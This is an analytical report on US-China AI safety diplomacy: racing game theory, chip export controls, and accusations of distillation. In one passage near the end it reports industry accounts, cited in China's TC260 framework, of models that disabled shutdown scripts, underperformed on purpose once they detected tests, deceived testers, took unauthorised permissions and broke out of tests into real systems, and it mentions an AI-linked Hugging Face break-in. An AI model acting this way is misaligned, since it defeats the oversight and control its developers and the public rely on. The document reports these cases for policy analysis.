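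If its rival is careful, a country that goes fast gains 3 points (8 instead of 5) and adds 15 percentage points of risk. Care is then the better choice when L is above 20 (0.15L > 3). If its rival is fast, the country still gains 3 points by going fast (5 instead of 2), but it adds only 5 percentage points of risk, because the rival has already created most of the danger. Care is then better only when L is above 60 (0.05L > 3).

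| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Country's expected payoff | L = 10 | L = 40 | L = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | Careful | 8 − 0.15L | 6.5 | 2 | −4 |
| Careful | Fast | 2 − 0.15L | 0.5 | −4 | −10 |
| Fast | Fast | 5 − 0.20L | 3 | −3 | −11 |

With L = 10, each country does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 6.5 points instead of 5 if the rival is careful, and 3 instead of 0.5 if the rival goes fast. Both therefore go fast and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't change the outcome, because a country that believes its rival's promise still does best by breaking its own. An agreement would need to penalize cheating by more than 1.5 points, the difference between 6.5 and 5.

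The prospect of future dealings can also sustain cooperation. Suppose the countries face the same choice repeatedly and one breach ends their cooperation for good. A country that cheats then gains 1.5 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is the better choice if each round is at least 43% likely to be followed by another. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

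With L = 40, each country prefers care if its rival is careful (a payoff of 5 against 2) and speed if its rival is fast (−3 against −4), so neither gains by switching alone when both are careful or both are fast. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. If a country thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 9p − 4 from care and 5p − 3 from speed, so care is better when p is above 25%. With L = 25, p would have to be above 70%.

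Talking can achieve the most in a stag hunt, because neither country wants to cheat a rival that it expects to be careful. But a promise to be careful is still weak evidence, because a country that had secretly decided to race would make the same promise. It would also want its rival to be careful, since it would then get 2 instead of −3. Publicly delaying a model's release would be more convincing.

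With L = 80, a country does better by being careful whether its rival is careful (5 rather than −4) or reckless (−10 rather than −11), so neither country needs a promise from the other. They could still benefit from comparing their views on what counts as careful. A careful country also loses 10 points if its rival is reckless, so it has a strong reason to share its evidence of danger with a government that thinks L is only 10.

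### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the same two games to explain arms races. He described how states that want only to protect themselves can end up threatening one another. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. AI has the same problem, since a model that helps American engineers repair their own software could also find flaws in Chinese software.

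Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does. In the game above, the only careful country gets just 2 points. If it could catch up quickly enough to raise that to 3.5, the upper threshold would fall from 60 to 30. With L = 40, it would then choose care whatever its rival did.

It follows that a country can gain by making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against a surprise attack. Jervis also recommends inspection and dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can check the other's behaviour before it risks much. An incident channel is one such small bargain.

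However, he warns that a country that obviously needs cooperation encourages its rival to demand concessions in return, and that leaders cannot bind their successors. He adds that a government too alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as Britain did with Hitler.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Openness does not always calm a race driven by fear. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety. The teams also have a level of enmity, and at the maximum, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

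In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with the highest level of enmity and a maximum ability of 2 face no risk of disaster if neither knows anyone's ability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own ability and 42% if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has little reason to think a small cut would decide the race. When both abilities are known, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. Having five teams instead of two, at the original level of enmity, raises it to 67%.

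This model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which changes the result. It defines "decisiveness" as how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is high, the race is more dangerous if states know each other's abilities than if each knows only its own. When decisiveness is lower, knowing each other's abilities makes the race safer, because states often find that they are too far apart for cutting corners to help.

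The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of Soviet weakness might have prevented that race. Another race began when the Sputnik satellite proved that the Soviet Union had a real but narrow lead. These cases were chosen to fit the model, so they do not test it.

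The United States and China have reason to be selective about what they share, because a description of how a test failed usually reveals less about who is ahead than a list of what an unreleased model can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues also caution governments against hype, because a state that wrongly believes a small lead will be decisive takes needless risks.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what it would take for two competitors to stop developing a risky technology. It opens with a conversation at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the paper's model, each firm profits from more advanced technology, but further development raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms'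 profits. The two economists note that the players could also be countries.

Both firms stop before the danger grows too great if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may race until disaster strikes if they find out slowly enough. The outcome also depends on trust, which in the model means confidence that the rival is rational and not a fanatic who will never stop. In the version where both would already be better off stopping, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms with little trust always race until disaster, while two rational firms with a lot of trust almost always stop. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible, much as in the stag hunt with L = 40.

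When trust is moderate, faster detection can make firms less likely to stop. If a firm will soon find out that its rival has stopped, it can wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Much faster detection solves this problem, so a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm where a large one would help. This result is about two idealised firms, and nobody has shown that governments behave the same way.

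### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how fear of sabotage, rather than trust, could restrain rivals. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each major power could sabotage a rival's AI project, for instance with a cyberattack. A government that expected sabotage would hesitate to try to dominate the world with AI. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The paper presents MAIM as a form of deterrence that may soon exist and says it does not advocate attacks.

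The threat of sabotage would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose sabotage lowers any fast country's payoff by 2 points on average. With L = 10, a country that goes fast alone now gets 4.5, less than the 5 it would get if both were careful. But if the other country goes fast, it still does better by going fast too, which gets it 1 instead of 0.5. Each country therefore still needs some confidence that the other will be careful.

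*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the view that the United States should race, accepts that threats of sabotage could slow both sides down. But it warns that the threats could escalate into a wider conflict, would not stop development permanently, and would stop working if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks.

Nuclear deterrence also had the advantage over MAIM that everyone would notice a nuclear attack. If an American data centre failed during a crisis, Washington might not know whether China had sabotaged it or an engineer had made a mistake. If both governments expected sabotage, they would also hide their projects, and neither could tell whether the other had stopped. MAIM may describe how the powers will come to behave, but it is a poor substitute for talking and, if anything, increases the need for a direct line for explaining accidents.

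### What the game leaves out

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. One problem with applying them to AI is that neither country is a single player. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the columnist Thorbecke (2026) observes that American companies blame China for their haste, although the strongest pressure seems to come from each other. If one American company will race no matter what Washington promises, most of the danger already exists when China makes its choice, so China should be careful only if L is above 60, rather than 20.

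The two countries are also not equal. Suppose the leader is so far ahead that going fast gains it only 1 point instead of 3. Its thresholds fall to about 7 and 20, so with L = 25 it is careful whatever the laggard does. The laggard's thresholds are still 20 and 60, so it is careful too, because the leader is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds something similar in a more elaborate model. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* adds that the leader can sometimes persuade a laggard not to pursue a dangerous discovery by sharing other discoveries in return.

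The governments may also disagree about L. If one thinks L is 10 and the other thinks it is 40, the first will go fast, and the second, knowing this, will go fast too. If the second instead thinks L is 80, it will be careful and fall behind. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough to make both careful, and it may leave that government worse off.

Even a very large L might not deter countries from racing. Suppose the chance of an accident is 15% whether one country races or both do. A country with a fast rival then gains 3 points by racing and adds no risk, so the size of L doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that if the reward for being first is large enough, the players will race as if the shared risk did not exist. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue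 that self-interest could instead lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The outcome depends heavily on whether one country's restraint would make the world noticeably safer, which nobody has measured.

Finally, the chance of an accident is fixed in the game. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because careful training and testing reduce the danger. This is the best reason to cooperate on technical safety, but safer technology can also tempt countries to race. With L = 30, the countries are in a stag hunt, and they get 5 each if both are careful. If shared research halved every accident risk, going fast alone would be worth 5.75, and they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma that gives them 2 each. If they had been racing anyway, the same research would have raised their payoff from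 −1 to 2. American and Chinese companies are already racing, so the second comparison is more relevant, and it favours sharing.

### What Americans and Chinese assume

Trump speaks as though L were small and the prize very large. He has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins" and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). If going fast alone were worth 50 points instead of 8, a country with a careful rival would race unless L exceeded 300. But his view of the risk may be shifting. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

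Amodei (2026) thinks L is large and growing. His September essay calling for slower progress, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites AI's increasing role in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants independent evaluators inside each company first, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

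He also wants the United States to keep its lead over China, partly by withholding chips. A country that is comfortably ahead has room to be careful, but the same policy makes it harder for China to be careful, because China would have to slow down while already behind. Jervis would have expected the policy to make China more reluctant to cooperate.

Beijing's response was hostile. The Commerce Ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei was trying to hold China back while admitting he would need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. These critics mainly question American motives, and they could be right about those even if Amodei is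 right about the danger. The state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China, as Thorbecke reports.

Chinese views of L vary too. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view and that the article did not call for slowing down.

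Chinese developers sound less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although its chief executive signed the scientists' red line against AI that improves itself without human approval. The company could respect that line by approving each step, but it would still be pursuing the process that Amodei wants to slow. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match human abilities but have not really absorbed the possibility that it could go far beyond them. If so, American researchers would probably say that these companies underestimate L.

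A belief that leads in AI are short-lived or not very useful can support cooperation just as well as a fear of catastrophe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, because factories, energy and alliances also matter. If a country that went fast alone got only 6 points and its rival got 4, both countries would be careful whenever L was above 20, whatever the other did.

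Others argue that useful cooperation needs little trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) says that the United States has a security interest in working with China on AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its frontier models or slow down. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could help just by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in Beijing the same week that the need for cooperation was growing. Thorbecke wants each government to learn what the other fears and how it is responding, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. She would keep these talks separate from economic competition, which the two governments have not done.

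These modest proposals are easier to defend than a joint slowdown, which would fail without enforcement if L = 10 and without confidence if L = 40. Comparing evidence about accidents is worthwhile in both cases, because it could show a government that L is higher than it thought. Opponents of cooperation who expect China to cheat have a good argument for checking its promises, and those who think an accident is unlikely could change their minds after seeing a bad one. The hardest people to persuade are those who believe that a lead in AI would be decisive and permanent. Trump comes closer to stating that belief than any other leader involved.

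## How does the contest over chips and models limit the talks?

The United States tries to stay ahead of China in AI mainly by restricting exports of the chips that companies need to train and run large models. Beijing used part of the 2024 Geneva talks to object to these controls. The newest control took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

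### The first chip controls

An American company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse, and others case by case. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and selling to them requires a licence for a wider range of goods. Many of its rules also cover chips that foreign factories, such as those in Taiwan, make with American technology.

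The first broad US export controls on chips date from 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the United States blocked China's access first to the chips, then to the tools for making them, and finally to the parts for building those tools.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with one another. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cut the exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China, where DeepSeek used one of them for its language model. In October 2023 the bureau based the limits on processing power instead, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) traces this pattern through several more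 rounds. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, a component of AI chips that China still struggles to make.

Biden's last attempt to restrict chip sales, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have limited how much computing power most of the world could buy, partly to stop Chinese companies from using computing power in other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

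### Selling the H200

Trump has tightened some controls and loosened others. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the proceeds, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government got 25%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review in January. The seller has to show that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders, and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do. The buyer has to screen its customers, and an independent American laboratory has to check the performance of every shipment. Because the chips are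 made in Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for this check, which lets the government collect a 25% import tariff on them.

By May the bureau had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, according to Reuters.

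That is only part of the explanation. The Congressional Research Service reports that China created its own approval system for imports of these chips, and that in November an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission. Chinese companies still seem to want Nvidia's products. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent may have ordered up to three million of a new workstation chip whose status under the American rules is unclear. The weak orders for the H200 therefore reflect the Chinese government's restrictions more than a lack of demand from Chinese companies.

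### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in Malaysia over the internet, which American rules did not clearly forbid. In July 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Kratsios said the company had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its models. Press reports then described how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had supplied data centres in South-East Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used.

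The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked sites. The bureau calculates this figure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H200s. According to one report, Moonshot has access to about 20,000 H200s, so a company that stayed below the limit would have far too little computing power to compete at the frontier.

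Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule formally cancels most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text of the rule to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which Bessent runs. He also leads the safety talks for the United States, and the controls his department was tightening are the ones his Chinese counterparts most resent.

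Beijing objected to the rule on 17 November, but Xi still met Trump two days later. The Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

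### Accusations of copying and cyberattacks

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. Developers often do this with their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that do it with American models, whose owners forbid it in their terms of use.

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies took billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from the models through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese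 government awareness". They allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

China's Commerce Ministry said the US accusation of distillation had no legal basis and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Beijing had made a similar accusation against American companies in July, AFP reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

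The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the ministry's first point does not answer their objection to the false identities and broken terms of use. But the volume of data does not support the agencies' claim that distillation forms "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a small share, although a weaker model can learn a lot from a small amount of a stronger model's reasoning.

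Distillation also matters for safety. An American company can use filters to block questions about pathogens and ban users who ask them, but a Chinese model trained on its model's answers would not inherit the filters or the bans. The same is true of any distilled model, though, whatever country it comes from.

Bessent has also said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. He did not name a model or an attack in the remarks Reuters reported. Many Chinese models are free to download, so an attack using one does not prove that the Chinese government or the developer was involved. American models are also used in attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, against about 30 targets. Beijing says it opposes hacking and acts against it.

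Both accusations would be natural subjects for the AI dialogue, but they are harder to discuss as shared problems when one government has publicly accused the other of complicity. China's Foreign Ministry rejected the distillation charge as a smear and, in the same response, called for the two AI powers to cooperate more (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

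### How far behind are Chinese models?

In the best-known public estimate, the research group Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single scale, then measures how long Chinese models took to match each score after an American model first reached it.

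This estimate predates Kimi K3, so the gap may have changed. It also covers only models that outsiders can test. The gap between each country's best internal models could be larger, because American companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Chinese models could also be further behind in everyday work than in tests if their developers have focused on the kinds of questions tests contain.

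Bessent was talking about the chip industry when he said that China was "probably many years behind". Some experts think China will have less computing power than the United States until at least 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chinese developers have so far stayed much closer than that to the frontier in AI models by using their chips efficiently, renting others abroad and, if the American agencies are right, distilling American models. The November rule is aimed at the renting of chips abroad.

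### China's countermeasures

China's most powerful response has been to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many other products. China dominates the processing of these metals, and in October 2025 it announced that foreign buyers would need licences for more of these materials and would have to say how they planned to use them. Exports of some products almost stopped.

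The following month, China suspended its new rules for a year in exchange for the United States suspending a rule that extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it. The American suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service says China was reportedly still slowing exports in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026.

Beijing also restricts its own companies. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singaporean company with Chinese origins that makes AI agents. In October it added 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to its list of controlled exports. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had also advised leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain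 them.

The limits on people and technologies may harm safety work more than the rare-earth controls do. A magnet shortage hurts carmakers, but Chinese engineers can contribute little to a technical meeting if they are not allowed to travel or explain how an agent works.

### Does Beijing demand chips in return for safety talks?

The record does not show a pattern of Beijing pulling back from safety cooperation when Washington tightened controls and offering more when Washington relaxed them. We would expect that pattern if Beijing had made cooperation conditional on looser controls.

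| Change in American policy | What happened next in AI diplomacy |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip controls | China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later and agreed to AI talks at Woodside |
| December 2024: controls on memory and more Chinese companies | No second round of talks, but Biden left office the next month |
| August 2025 to January 2026: approval of H20 and H200 sales | No official AI talks until after Anthropic announced Mythos in April |
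| September 2026: distillation charge | The New York talks went ahead 12 days later |
| November 2026: rule on data centres | The Shenzhen meeting went ahead, but there is no public record of a separate AI session |

The last row is the most ambiguous. China may have dropped a technical session in protest, but neither government has said so, and both were short of time for unrelated reasons.

Beijing's requests once talks have begun are better evidence for a link. Chinese officials raised export controls in Geneva in 2024, and Singer reports that the United States refused to exchange chips for safety that year. The rare-earth exchange shows that Beijing can set clear terms when it wants to, but it has publicly set none for talking about AI safety. It may still want something in return for commitments that would constrain it, such as inspections or limits on what its companies build. Nobody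 can test this yet, because Washington has not asked for such commitments.

### Does Washington treat the controls as safety policy?

The controls are officially meant to protect national security, above all by keeping advanced computing away from the Chinese military and keeping the United States ahead. Preventing accidents is not among the main aims. Under the terms for selling the H200, for example, a Chinese buyer has to keep unauthorised users off the chips, but the bureau does not require it to test its models for dangerous abilities or report incidents. The bureau justified both restricting chips and allowing these sales by the need for American leadership in AI.

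Washington has also eased controls in exchange for a share of Nvidia's revenue, and suspended the rule on subsidiaries to get rare earths. Between October 2025 and late November 2026 it added no Chinese companies to the Entity List, and the Congressional Research Service says Washington held back some measures to make progress before leaders' meetings. Washington would be less willing to make these trades if it saw the controls as protection against catastrophe.

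Washington came closest to using export controls for safety in June 2026, against an American company. After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, officials reportedly found possible ways around the models' protections. They ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order a few weeks later, after Anthropic promised to report malicious use and to work with the government on future releases.

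That order applied to all foreigners and had little to do with China specifically. In November the bureau abolished the formal control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Biden's officials had created the control in January 2025, and Trump's had never applied it. The control was probably the part of the system that most resembled safety policy, since a stolen or transferred model can be dangerous even if its new owner has few chips.

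Bessent argues that American leadership is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But he treats the controls and the talks as separate subjects, and his proposal for an alert system left out chips. This separation suits Washington, which can then discuss incidents without giving anything up, but Beijing has less reason to accept it.

### Would a bigger lead help or hurt?

Supporters of the controls, such as Amodei, think that a long lead gives the United States room to be careful and that a weaker China would have more reason to negotiate. The theory of races gives some support to the first claim. The second fits Beijing's agreement to talks in 2026, soon after an American company announced a model that no Chinese developer could match. But the model's danger explains that agreement equally well, and the danger would have existed whoever built the model first.

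The evidence that a lead makes a country more careful is weak. The United States has been ahead throughout, but Trump still cites the fear of falling behind as his reason for being wary of rules. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS in an interview that *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes, but he did not want regulation to leave the country in "a deep second position". He also said, wrongly, that China had no such restrictions; Chinese regulators assess models before their release. A lead of seven months would also leave little room for caution, because it would be gone if American companies stopped for that long while China continued at its usual pace.

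Opponents of export controls argue that the controls convince Chinese leaders that talk of safety is a cover for containment. China's official statements support this, although Beijing has reason to exaggerate its distrust to get the controls lifted. The distrust is also older than the controls. In 2014, eight years before the first broad restrictions, China adopted a plan to build its own chip industry.

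The controls seem to have sped up that plan. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls "galvanized" governments and companies into building a domestic supply, though it notes that complete data do not exist. Beijing now requires companies that build or expand chip factories in China to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Washington can get less by offering or withholding American chips if China needs them less.

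Loosening the controls has not earned much trust either. After Trump approved the H200, Beijing restricted its import and pressed for better chips and memory. Critics of the controls could reply that a single exception with a 25% charge showed little goodwill. The evidence so far suggests that the controls limit how much the two sides will tell each other but do not determine whether they meet. Meetings with limited disclosure may be enough for something as modest as an incident channel.

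### Pressure at home

American negotiators may soon have less to offer, because three bills in Congress would tighten the export controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set standards for security features in exported chips. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

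All three are in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress is on track to pass them within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 9 December 2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had defeated a similar measure with the White House's help, but the Megaspeed affair has since weakened the company's influence. US officials allege that a Megaspeed executive who had a relationship with Huang was a Chinese spy, and senators publicly questioned Huang about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

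Both parties support the bills, and Democrats especially have made Trump's dealings with Xi an issue. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that three Democratic senators, including the party's leader, Charles Schumer, held a news conference during Xi's visit in September to press the president. The administration is also divided. Bessent has said that his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differ over chips, though he played down the differences after Shenzhen. This pressure probably explains why Washington announced the data-centre rule three days before a leaders' meeting, although it had usually held such measures back.

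The Chinese embassy condemned the bills in July and accused lawmakers of "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the bills become law, Trump will find it harder to promise Xi better chips in exchange for concessions. That could remove a distraction from the safety talks, since both delegations would know that chips were not negotiable. But it could also convince Chinese officials that they have nothing to gain from the talks.

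Politics in Beijing is harder to observe, but one conflict of interest is visible. Internet companies want Nvidia's chips now, while the government wants customers for Huawei and other domestic manufacturers. Strict American controls help those manufacturers by removing their main competitor. The Commerce Ministry, which speaks for China on the AI dialogue, also announces the countermeasures, so its officials have to defend Chinese industry and cooperate with the Americans at the same time. In September the Foreign Ministry dismissed calls to slow the development of frontier models. A Chinese official would find it hard to argue for limits on domestic developers while Washington was cutting off their computing power.

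## What safety work can rivals share, and can they check each other's promises?

American and Chinese officials could work together on safety without first settling their dispute over chips. They would need to fear some of the same dangers and find work that reduces them without strengthening the other country's AI. If they wanted promises that restrain companies, each would also need a way to check whether the other was keeping its promises.

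### Where the two governments see the same dangers

The fullest official Chinese list of AI risks is in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 drafted the framework under the guidance of the internet regulator and published it on 14 September, six days before the New York talks, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies do not have to follow the framework, but regulators may treat it as a benchmark.

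The United States has no equivalent document. An outsider has to piece together its position from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, officials' statements and the work of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025 and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

The Chinese text is more explicit about loss of control than the Action Plan. TC260 warns that a model may take system permissions nobody gave it, deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse instructions. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that deliberately did worse once they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test and into real systems to improve their scores, which sounds like the Hugging Face break-in, though the committee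 names no company. The Action Plan mostly treats control as a research problem. It calls for a programme to understand and control models better, but doesn't describe how people might lose control of one.

China has begun testing for AI risks as well as writing about them. In February 2026 CAICT, a state-backed institute, released a new version of its safety benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, Concordia AI reports. But Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the internet regulator, said that China urgently needs regular specialist tests of models' safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

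The two governments' concerns overlap most on cyberattacks. TC260 worries that an attacker with little skill could carry out a complex operation by describing it in ordinary language, and that an agent doing legitimate work might start an attack on its own. CAISI tests American models for hacking ability, and in June 2026 the administration cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models because of the danger. But TC260 also warns that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of power in cyberspace, which implies that a strong American model is a threat to China even if criminals never get access to it.

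Biological misuse is also a shared concern. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the 2025 version of China's framework gave more weight to AI's possible role in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of combining AI with biology. The American plan would have CAISI test models for biological risks and would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

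The United States and China disagree most about content. TC260 counts it as a safety failure if someone tricks a model into producing illegal information, which in China includes forbidden political content. The Action Plan told the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and CAISI criticised DeepSeek's models in 2025 for repeating Party narratives. A shared test would have to exclude political content, because US evaluators can mark down a Chinese model for answers its developer needs to satisfy Chinese regulators.

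The framework also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk, because they could cut developers off from chips and software. Chinese delegates now have a safety document to cite if they bring up chips at a safety meeting.

### Forty-four documents compared

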